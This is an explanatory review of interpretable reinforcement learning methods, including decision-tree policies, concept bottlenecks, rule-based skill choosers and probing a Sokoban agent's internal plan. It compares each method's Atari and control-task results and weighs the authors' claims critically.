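1. Each test holds a score and a threshold for every feature, and it uses the feature with the highest score.
2. The algorithm subtracts the threshold from the feature's value to get a number z, and computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. It rounds the result to get the answer. If z is 0.4, the formula gives 0.60, which rounds to 1, or "yes".
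3. The agent acts on the rounded answers, so its policy is an ordinary tree at every moment of training.
4. To adjust the scores and thresholds, the algorithm ignores the rounding and works out how the unrounded 0.60 would have changed.

The adjustments come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. As is standard, a neural network estimates future reward during training, but the agent doesn't need it to act. Trees are less stable to train than networks because changing the test at the top can send every state down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount.

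Marton and colleagues define "information loss" as the gap in reward between the policy that the algorithm trained and the readable policy that people receive. They measure it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. A result above 0.8 counts as large. The loss was 3.4 for distilled trees with a depth of five tests, 2.5 for distilled trees with a depth of eight, and 3.1 for soft trees converted into ordinary ones. For SYMPOL, which has no conversion step, it was −0.02, as expected.

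They also compared average reward over 25 test episodes (higher is better):

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Converted soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −80 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| MountainCar (rock a car up a hill) | 94 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum (swing up and hold a pendulum) | −323 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |
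| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | −57 | −150 | −221 | 241 |

On LunarLander, the SYMPOL tree lost no information in conversion but still scored 298 points less than the network. Marton and colleagues accept that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships, but expect them to do better when the inputs are categories, such as "wall" or "lava". In a grid world of this kind, where the agent must get through a gap in a strip of lava, the tree averaged 0.95 and the network 0.76, presumably because the tree found a good policy more easily.

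SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, or roughly 25 tests, compared with 292 nodes for the distilled trees of depth eight. At that size, people can find the general rule. For example, the MountainCar tree pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed, and uses the car's position mainly to decide how hard to push.

Reading a tree can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the reward. In a grid world called DistShift, an agent consistently avoided lava and reached a goal in the top right corner. Its tree showed that it was only avoiding lava and keeping an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had not learned to look for the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree suggested it would. Neural policies failed in the same way, but finding that out required testing them with the right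 changes to the layout. After training with random positions, SYMPOL produced a tree that identified the goal, and the agent solved the new layouts.

### SCoBots, from objects to actions

The tasks above supply the agent with a short list of meaningful numbers or categories. An Atari game supplies a picture, so a fully readable policy needs a readable route from the picture to the concepts as well. Delfosse and colleagues designed Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) to provide one. They build and use a policy in four stages:

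1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen. Each has a type, a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and, in some games, an orientation.
2. A fixed set of formulas computes relational concepts from these objects, such as the horizontal distance between two of them or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns by PPO to choose actions from the concepts.
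4. VIPER distils that network into a decision tree, which replaces it.

The first two stages make up g, and the tree is f. People write the formulas in the second stage, so a concept called "distance" contains only the distance, provided the positions are right. This removes one way for hidden information to leak into a concept.

Relational concepts suit the tree because it tests one number at a time. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on two positions, but subtracting one from the other reduces it to a single test. Without relational concepts, the trees did worse in six of nine games. In Skiing, one action is simple to explain. The agent steers right because its horizontal distance from the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

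Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent three times on nine Atari games, for 20 million frames per run. "Guidance" in this table means that people removed concepts they thought unnecessary and, in some games, added extra rewards:

| Game | SCoBots with guidance | SCoBots without guidance | Network playing from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 137.4 | 106.6 | 102.2 |
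| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as pixel-based networks in all nine games and better in five, including Boxing. The table supports most of this. Guided SCoBots scored higher than the networks in seven games and almost the same in Freeway. But in Boxing they scored 21 points lower, and only the unguided version outscored the network.

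The neural networks that SCoBots were compared with were not especially strong. Delfosse and colleagues trained them on raw game scores, in a harder version of the games that repeats the agent's last action a quarter of the time. In the older version, with rewards limited to a narrow range during training, the same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. SCoBots also played the harder version, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a network with better settings or longer training might have done much better.

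The extra rewards account for some of the largest gains. Without guidance, SCoBots scored the same in Skiing as the pixel network, and both did worse than random play. The game gives its main reward only at the end, based on how many gates the skier has passed, so it is hard to learn which actions helped. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for approaching the flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so they added another reward for speed, and the score rose by more than 16,000. The pixel network received neither reward, so this gain doesn't show whether a tree can match a network. The Kangaroo agent also received an extra reward.

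Removing concepts helped less consistently. In Boxing, people removed each object's previous position, speed and velocity, so the agent had no information about how its opponent was moving. That may be why guidance lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0.

The agents also benefited from near-perfect object positions, taken from the game's memory. To simulate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels at random. Agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents used the neural selector, and a tree may tolerate errors less well. On readability, the researchers say they are considering shallower trees for future work.

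### Starting from pixels

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) presents a version of SCoBots that finds the objects itself. One network learns, without labels, to redraw each frame as a background plus separate objects, using motion to locate them better. An algorithm then sorts the objects into types by similarity and tracks them from frame to frame. For the action selector f, the researchers distilled a neural network into if-then rules instead of a tree. When several rules apply, a majority vote decides the action, so a reader has to check all of them.

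Because Grandien and colleagues swapped the components one at a time, their results show where reward was lost. The figures below are averages over five test games, for the settings in which the complete system did best:

| Source of object positions | Action selector | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned from pixels | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
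| Learned from pixels | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None (network plays from pixels) | Neural network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The complete readable system came within two points of the pixel network in Pong but fell almost 40 points short in Boxing, mainly because of the object extractor. Replacing the network with rules lowered the Boxing score by less than two points when positions were accurate, but by 13 when they were learned. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate when one component feeds the next. This makes it harder to generalize from the original SCoBots results to a robot with a camera, although object recognition may be easier to improve than the rules.

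The Pong result also depended on people shortening the list of concepts. The rules scored 14.4 with the shortened list and −7.6 with the full one, even though the neural selector they were distilled from did equally well with either. The distillation method apparently could not handle the irrelevant concepts in the full list.

### A proof that small trees can be optimal

Experiments can show whether a particular method found a good decision tree, but they can't establish that none exists. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved that for every maze of a certain kind, a decision tree of limited depth reaches the goal by the shortest route from any starting point.

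The maze is a grid with d dimensions. It contains k obstacles, each a rectangle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) with sides parallel to the axes. The agent moves one step at a time along one axis, every move works as intended, and each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. The tree receives the agent's coordinates, and each test may compare a weighted sum of them with a threshold. Under these assumptions, an optimal tree exists with depth

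O(log k + 2ᵈ)

which means that the number of tests before each action grows no faster than log k + 2ᵈ, up to a constant factor. In two dimensions the second term is just 4, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

The proof reduces an infinite grid to a limited number of points. In two dimensions it goes as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely free or completely blocked. Call the points where lines cross "corners". There are at most about 4k² of them.
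2. An agent in a free rectangle can reach any of its corners without hitting anything. Since it can move only along the axes, many routes between two points have the same length, and Mansour and colleagues show that it can always travel by way of corners without adding a step.
3. The agent therefore needs only the shortest routes between corners, which a standard algorithm can compute.
4. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, which takes about log k tests per axis. It then compares the rectangle's four corners, adding the distance to each corner to the remaining distance from there to the goal, and picks the smallest total.

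With 100 obstacles, this comes to about eight tests per axis and three to choose the corner, or 19 in all. Doubling the number of obstacles adds roughly one test per axis.

The result also holds if each move has a fixed chance of leaving the agent where it was, because this slows every route equally. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether it holds under other kinds of randomness. The 2ᵈ term limits the result to problems with few dimensions. Mansour and colleagues suggest that choosing drug doses for a patient resembles a maze in which unsafe doses are the obstacles. With three drugs the term is 8, but with twenty it is over a million. The method also needs a complete map of the obstacles, whereas a reinforcement learning agent normally has to discover them. The theorem therefore shows that a good tree exists and how to build it from a map, but not that an agent could learn it.

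It also assumes that a shallow tree is readable. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) question whether we can be sure of this when the tree's tests use weighted sums. Such tests are called oblique because, on a plot of two features, they draw a slanted line instead of a horizontal or vertical one. They cite user studies that found ordinary trees easier to understand than oblique ones. A policy that looks readable could depend on a test such as "is 0.97 × position − 30.8 × velocity above −0.6?", which a person can calculate but will struggle to interpret.

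The objection holds for oblique trees in general, but it is weaker for this construction in two dimensions. The tests that find the rectangle and the comparisons between neighbouring corners use one coordinate at a time. Only a comparison between opposite corners is oblique, and it just checks whether the sum or difference of the two coordinates is above some number.

The size of the tree is a more serious problem for readers. The lines from 100 obstacles can divide the maze into about 40,000 rectangles, and the tree has at least one ending for each rectangle the agent can enter. A person could work out any move in about 19 steps, which meets one of Lipton's two standards for simulatability. Understanding the whole policy, his other standard, would require making sense of tens of thousands of endings.

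## The case for readable rules that choose among neural skills

Trees and rule lists often become too long to read because they have to choose every movement. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and surfaces before the oxygen runs out. A few sentences can explain these goals, but specifying when to turn, dodge or fire takes many more rules. Some researchers therefore use readable rules only to choose a goal, such as "rescue a diver", and use a neural network to choose the movements.

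*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hierarchical policies, in which a low-level policy, or skill, learns each subtask and a high-level policy chooses among the skills as though they were actions. *SDRL* (2018) had already put a planner that works with explicit symbols above neural controllers, and claimed that this improved "task-level interpretability".

In *Detect, Understand, Act* (2022), Mitchener, Tuckey and colleagues built an agent that learned a ranked list of rules for choosing among nine neural skills. They tested it in Animal-AI, a set of simulated arenas based on tests of animal intelligence. In plain English, the main rules are to climb a ramp if there is one, otherwise to collect rewards if there is no lava, otherwise to look behind anything that may be hiding the goal, and to turn around if the agent sees nothing. The agent learned its rules from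 only seven training arenas, yet it would have come third in a competition with 60 entries.

*ConceptTree* uses a decision tree to choose skills for a real robot. In one example, the robot had already put bread in a microwave, but its value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave. Setting that value to 1 changed the choice to "close the microwave", which was correct. On average, the tree got 95% of the way through a task with fruit and snacks before its first wrong choice, but only 37% of the way through making coffee. These figures measure only the choice of skills, not whether the robot carried them out successfully. *ConceptTree* also doesn't compare the tree with a neural network trained to choose skills from the same concepts, so it's unclear whether a tree chooses less accurately.

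### NUDGE, with a rule for every movement

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, which uses rules to choose movements directly. NUDGE starts with a trained neural network and some very general rules. It adds conditions to the rules one at a time, keeps the rules whose actions best match the network's, and then learns a weight for each rule from reward. In a game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door, one rule makes the agent jump if an enemy is close.

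Rules like this are easy to edit. In another game, the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. The researchers changed the game so that colour mattered instead of size, then replaced one condition in the rules to match. The agent scored 3.26 without retraining, while a neural network, which they could not edit in this way, scored −0.37.

### How NEXUS chooses a skill

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, argue that rules for movements become too complex in harder games. Their alternative, NEXUS, repeats four steps:

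1. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. In the experiments, this list comes from the game itself.
2. A chooser picks one of the skills. In Seaquest these are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing.
3. The neural network for that skill picks a movement.
4. The game advances one step, and the chooser picks again. A skill can therefore lose control at any moment.

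Each skill has its own reward function, written as a few lines of code. The surfacing skill, for example, earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills. All the skills learn from every step, whichever one is in control, so if the submarine picks up a diver while it is fighting, the rescue network learns from that too. The language model GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for Seaquest from the game's manual, and the researchers then revised them.

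They compared three kinds of chooser. The neural chooser is a network that estimates how much game reward would follow if each skill took over, and it picks the skill with the highest estimate. The symbolic chooser has no network and follows a fixed list of rules. For Seaquest, the list is:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine is carrying a full load of six divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is nearby, fight.
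3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to pick up, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The mixed chooser uses rules to make a shortlist and a network to choose from it:

chosen skill = argmax Q_top(s, k), over the skills k for which cₖ(s) = 1

Q_top(s, k) is the network's estimate of the return if skill k takes over in state s. cₖ(s) is 1 if the rules allow skill k in that state and 0 if they don't. In Seaquest, the rules always allow fighting. They allow a rescue when there is a diver to pick up, and surfacing when oxygen is low or the submarine is full.

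Suppose there is a diver nearby, plenty of oxygen and room on board, and the network's estimates are 8 for fighting, 11 for a rescue and 14 for surfacing. The agent goes for the diver because surfacing, despite its higher estimate, isn't on the shortlist. When oxygen runs low, the rules add surfacing to the shortlist but don't remove fighting. Reading the rules therefore shows that the surfacing skill won't take over too early, but doesn't guarantee that it will take over in time.

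### What the rule count leaves out

Emunds and colleagues compared the size of their rules for Seaquest with a NUDGE policy for the same game:

| Policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic chooser | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, mixed chooser | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The difference is large, but most of it comes from what the count leaves out. Ten of NUDGE's rules cover aiming, firing and dodging, and another four cover steering towards a diver. NEXUS replaces all fourteen with two neural networks, which are not counted. The other two NUDGE rules make the submarine go up when oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers, and NEXUS has almost the same rule. For the mixed chooser, the 2.5 checks produce only a shortlist rather than a decision.

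The figure of 23.56 also depends on how people read the rules. Emunds and colleagues assume that a reader starts at the top, checks every condition of each rule that fails, and is equally likely to stop at any of the 16 rules. A reader who abandoned each rule at its first false condition might need as few as 10.4 checks.

NUDGE evaluates all its weighted rules together rather than stopping at the first one that fits. It gives each condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, then converts the results into a probability for each action. To work out those probabilities by hand, a person would have to check all 46 conditions and do the arithmetic. The weights can matter a great deal. When Delfosse and colleagues set every weight to 1 in a game about opening chests with matching keys, the score fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play.

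A few rules can be enough to control movements, but an agent with so few may play badly. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) ran NUDGE on Seaquest with only six rules, which would need about five checks by the same method of counting. The agent had no rule for shooting and scored 64, compared with 837 for a neural network. In Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby, the agent had three rules: climb when on a ladder, and otherwise move left or right towards one. It scored 3,058, compared with 790 for the network. The argument for hiding movements inside neural skills is much stronger in Seaquest, where the player has to aim and dodge constantly.

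Emunds and colleagues note that their counts are within the five to nine items that people can hold in working memory, but they have not yet tested whether people understand NEXUS agents better. A user study could ask people to predict what the submarine will do next, which would show how much they lose by not being able to read the skills.

### Reward, rescues and simpler games

The researchers trained each agent six times with different random seeds. They measured both the game's reward and progress towards the goal in its manual, which is to rescue divers in Seaquest and to reach the top platform in Kangaroo. They also tested the trained agents on versions of the games with all threats removed. PPO and PQN are standard neural networks that received the same lists of objects:

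| Agent | Seaquest reward | Divers rescued | Divers rescued, no threats | Kangaroo reward | Level completed | Level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural chooser | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic chooser | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed chooser | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
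| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |

Figures above 100% presumably mean that some agents went on to the next level.

The comparison between the three NEXUS agents is the most informative because they differ mainly in the chooser. In Seaquest, replacing the neural chooser with four readable rules did not reduce reward. In Kangaroo, average reward fell from 1,889 to 1,030, but the neural chooser's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1,771) that six runs are too few to tell whether the loss is real. The agents with rules also climbed further, so some of the neural chooser's extra reward probably came from something other than reaching the top.

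The rules helped most when the researchers removed the threats from Seaquest. PPO, PQN and the neural chooser all earned no reward, even though the change made the game easier for a person. The symbolic chooser kept sending the submarine to collect divers and bring them to the surface, and its reward rose to 9,417. The mixed chooser earned 2,483, perhaps because its network could still select fighting when there were no enemies left. In Kangaroo, however, the symbolic chooser completed much less of the level without threats than with them.

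NUDGE climbed further in Kangaroo than any version of NEXUS, both with and without threats. Emunds and colleagues fairly attribute NUDGE's results in the simplified games largely to detailed handwritten rules, but NEXUS also needed a lot of human work. For Seaquest, the researchers dropped one of the four skills GPT-4o proposed, changed the reward functions for the other three, set the thresholds and reordered the rules.

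The separate skills seem to matter. A single network trained on the same skill rewards, combined in three different ways, learned some of the skills but could not coordinate them, and it performed much worse than NEXUS. The researchers also made the object positions less reliable by removing 10% of detections and adding small errors to the rest. In Seaquest, every agent did much worse when these errors appeared only after training, but NEXUS lost little performance when it was trained with them.

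### What a skill's name doesn't tell people

Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill's training rewards, but not how the agent carries it out. GPT-4o proposed rewarding the fighting skill when the number of enemies fell, but in the final version the skill earns 1 when the game's score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life. Rescuing divers also raises the score, as the results without enemies show, so this reward does not restrict the skill to fighting. The mixed chooser selects this skill for roughly 73% of the game. People can find this mismatch by reading the reward function, which is an advantage over an ordinary network, but they would miss it if they relied on the skill's name.

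The mixed chooser's network also makes more of the decisions than the short rules suggest. The rescue skill is in control on about 20% of steps, which is 30% of the steps where the rules allow it. The rules must therefore allow it on about two thirds of steps, and because they always allow fighting too, the network makes the final choice on those steps. Surfacing is in control on 70% of the steps where the rules allow it, so on the other 30% the submarine does something else despite low oxygen or a full load. Performance dropped clearly in both games when the researchers replaced the network with a random choice from the shortlist, so the choices the rules leave open have a large effect on how well the agent plays.

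A skill can also learn to respond to things that its description leaves out. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to order neural skills in Craftax, a game of mining and crafting. Each skill's description lists what it requires and what it achieves. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent gathers wood, builds a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and then mines stone. During training, each skill gets some credit for the success of later ones. The skill for collecting iron therefore learns not to rush towards ore if that would leave the agent in poor health next to an enemy, although the skill's description mentions neither health nor enemies.

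This behaviour is useful, and SCALAR's agents found a diamond in 88.2% of games, 1.9 times as often as the best alternative. But a person who reads the plan won't know why the agent is walking away from the iron. NEXUS keeps the skills' rewards separate, so each reward function describes more completely what its skill is trained to do. However, training then gives each skill less incentive to leave the agent in a good position for the next one.

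### BlendRL, which mixes rules and a network

BlendRL keeps readable rules for movements but adds a neural network that can also control them. Both give a probability to every action, and the agent combines them:

π(a | s) = β · π_neural(a | s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a | s)

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the network's share of the decision. Suppose β is 0.9, the network gives "fire" a probability of 0.7 and the rules give it 0.1. The agent then fires with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

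A second set of weighted rules determines β. In Seaquest, a nearby enemy or missile shifts control towards the network, and a full load of divers shifts it towards the rules. GPT-4o wrote both sets of rules, and training adjusted their weights. The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o that the submarine can shoot, to see whether the network could make up for missing knowledge.

In both Kangaroo and Seaquest, the readable rules for setting β earned about twice as much reward over ten random seeds as a network that set β. Together with the NEXUS results in Seaquest, this suggests that readable rules can determine when to use a network without losing reward, at least in games where people can describe the relevant situations.

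BlendRL's overall scores are harder to interpret. Shindo and colleagues report 12,619 in Kangaroo, compared with 790 for a neural network, but they removed the falling coconuts and repeated the first level. The network's score may come from the ordinary game, since it is identical to the one in the earlier SCoBots comparison. When Emunds and colleagues ran BlendRL, it scored 1,956 in Kangaroo and 2,139 in Seaquest. It rescued 15.8 divers on average, more than any version of NEXUS, though its results varied widely between runs. It also completed more of the Kangaroo level. NEXUS has no clear performance advantage in these results.

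BlendRL and NEXUS leave different parts of the agent's behavior unexplained. When the rules are in control in BlendRL, people can read the reason for each movement, such as going left because there is a diver on the left. When an enemy comes close, control passes mostly to a network that has no stated goal beyond earning reward, so the agent is hardest to read when a mistake could lose it a life. When NEXUS uses a symbolic chooser, people can always see which skill is active and which rule selected it, but they can never read why the submarine turned left.

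## The case for leaving the network unrestricted and explaining it afterwards

BlendRL and NEXUS combine rules with a network, which leaves part of the agent unreadable. Other researchers train an unrestricted network for reward alone and then study what it has learned. Explaining the network afterwards doesn't change the policy, so it can't lower the reward. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) gives this as an advantage over policies with readability built in.

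Researchers also don't have to choose the list of concepts before training. A network may learn to rely on something its designers would never have listed, although researchers still have to guess what to look for. Importance maps, a common way to explain a trained network, have misled people about a Pong agent, so the methods described here involve either examining the inside of the network or copying it.

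### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Some pushes make the puzzle impossible to finish, so a good player has to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from 250 million steps of play, without a built-in model of the rules or a search procedure. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board and updates them three times before each move. Networks of this kind play better with extra time to compute, which looks like planning but could have another cause.

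Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track two concepts for each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The current board doesn't show the correct values, so the researchers had to let the agent finish the level and then look back at what it did.

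They tested for these concepts with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. For each possible answer k, the probe computes

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers for one square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. It picks the answer with the highest total. A probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the work.

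The agent never touches most squares again, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For each of the five possible predictions, F1 combines how often the probe is right when it makes that prediction with the share of true cases it identifies. Macro F1 is the average of these five scores, so a probe that always predicted "never" would score at most 0.2.

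Probes that received the network's internal values scored far higher than probes that received the raw board. Raw-board probes that saw only one square were easy to beat, because the raw description of that square can't show where the targets are. The comparison still shows that the network combines information from across the board. Giving the probes a 3×3 patch of internal values hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

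The plan also improved with time. When the agent had to wait five steps at the start of a level, which allowed 15 extra updates, the decoded values matched its later actions more closely. These values, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

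### Changing the plan

A network can hold information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. They did this by adding a probe's weights to the internal values for a square:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding the weights for "never" along a route tells the network, in effect, that the agent won't go that way. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type:

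| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random numbers redirected the agent about 30% of the time, and the rate varied widely from one random set to another, so almost any disturbance to the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. The 56.2% rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive compared with the control's 31.5%. In the third layer, the rate was 80.6%, against 4.1% for the control, and that difference is hard to explain unless the agent uses the plan.

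This access is useful because an operator could see where a box is going before the agent pushes it, and perhaps redirect it. Zabounidis and colleagues could correct their tag-playing robots in a similar way, but they had trained the concepts into the network, whereas the Sokoban agent learned to represent a plan without being explicitly trained to.

It is much less clear why the agent prefers one plan to another. Bush and colleagues describe a process that resembles a simultaneous search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They base that description largely on examples, and nobody could use it to work out by hand what the agent will plan on a new board. They also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether other agents learn to plan in other environments.

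### Giving single neurons a name

Jiang and colleagues work at a finer scale and try to say what each neuron in a layer responds to. They start with simple yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17", and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The procedure for each neuron is as follows:

1. Run the network on 10,000 states and record whether the neuron's output is above zero, which counts as active.
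2. Work out in which of those states each candidate concept is true.
3. Score each candidate by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the concept is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.
4. Keep the ten best candidates, combine them into longer ones and score those, up to a length of five simple concepts.

For example, if a neuron is active in 1,000 states, a concept is true in 1,000 states, and 900 states are in both groups, the similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

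In Blackjack, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The player can "hit" (take another card) or "stick", and sees one of the dealer's cards. Jiang and colleagues found these matches in a network that estimates the value of each action:

| Neuron | Best-matching concept | Similarity | Weight for "stick" | Weight for "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
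| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 60 | Player has 20 or 21 without a usable ace, and dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

The weights show how an active neuron affects the choice. Neuron 28 raises the value of sticking more than the value of hitting, which makes sense for a high hand. Neuron 13 lowers both values, but the value of sticking falls further, which favours hitting. Nobody programmed the network to play this way, which is recognisably how people play Blackjack.

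A concept that is true in most states can get a high similarity score without revealing much about the neuron. If a concept holds in 85% of states, a neuron that is always active will match it with a similarity of 0.85. This makes neuron 6's score of 0.89 less informative than neuron 28's 0.92, because most hands don't add up to 9, 10 or 11. Treating a neuron as either active or inactive also discards the size of its output, which the rest of the network uses.

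To validate the names, Jiang and colleagues changed the state and observed the neuron's output. With a hand of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28's output was 2.044 and the agent stuck. When they changed the hand to 14, the output fell to −1.030 and the agent hit. They conclude that the concepts capture the network's decision-making logic, but the test shows only that neuron 28 tracks high hands. Changing the hand also affects every other neuron that depends on it, and any competent player would hit on 14 against a 9. To show that neuron 28 drives the decision, they would have to leave the hand at 20 and change only the neuron, as Bush and colleagues did with their agent's plan.

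The names are also harder to read in LunarLander, a less tidy task. Neuron 19 is active when either leg touches the ground, but the best match for neuron 5, which matters for firing the left engine, is a formula with five conditions on position, tilt and sideways speed. The layer has 64 neurons, so a full description could take 320 conditions at five each, along with the weights that combine the neurons into action values. The method also skips neurons that are active in 5% of states or fewer, which could include one that responds only to a rare emergency.

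### From a concept that is present to a rule

If a Pong network receives the whole screen, including the score display, a probe may be able to read the score from the network's internal values simply because the score was in the picture. That shows only that the concept is present. If changing those values makes the paddle move differently, the network uses the score, at least in the states tested. As with concept policies, each intervention covers only one state. People still wouldn't know how the network combines the score with the ball's position. It might play differently whenever it is behind, or only on the last point.

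Shapley values, a method from game theory, make the one-state answer more reliable. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Take the earlier example of an agent that moves the paddle up if the ball is above it or heading upwards. When both are true, changing either one alone has no effect. Suppose each is true half the time, independently of the other. With neither feature known, the probability that the paddle goes up is 0.75, and learning that either is true raises it to 1. Whichever feature is revealed first gets credit for the 0.25 increase, so each gets 0.125 on average. These values correctly show that both features matter, but they describe one decision and not the rule behind it.

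### Copying the network into a linear model

The remaining approach does produce a complete rule. Researchers distil the network into a simpler copy, as VIPER does with trees, but keep the network in control and use the copy to explain it. The copy can be linear, with one weighted sum of features for each action. For LunarLander, which has eight features and four actions, a linear copy has 32 weights and four constants, and each weight means the same thing in every state. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) builds the copy around concepts.

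However, the rule describes the copy rather than the network. People usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network, but high fidelity can mislead, as it did in Bastani and colleagues' corridor. In an invented example, each point in Pong lasts 100 steps, and the two steps just before the ball arrives decide whether the paddle reaches it. The network wins 90% of points. One copy matches the network on the other 98 steps but gets those two wrong, so its fidelity is 98% but it loses every point. Another copy differs on 20 steps while the ball is far away, so its fidelity is 80%, but it still wins 90% of points. Someone who compared the first copy with the network in 50 randomly chosen states would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no difference.

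Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, make the same point about financial trading, where most of the profit comes from a few large price changes. Their method uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse an action is than what the network would normally do. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that

J(copy) − J(network) ≥ Ā − γD² / 2(1 − γ)³

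where J is expected return and Ā is the average advantage of the copy's choices in states the network visits. D is the total difference between their action probabilities in the state where they differ most.

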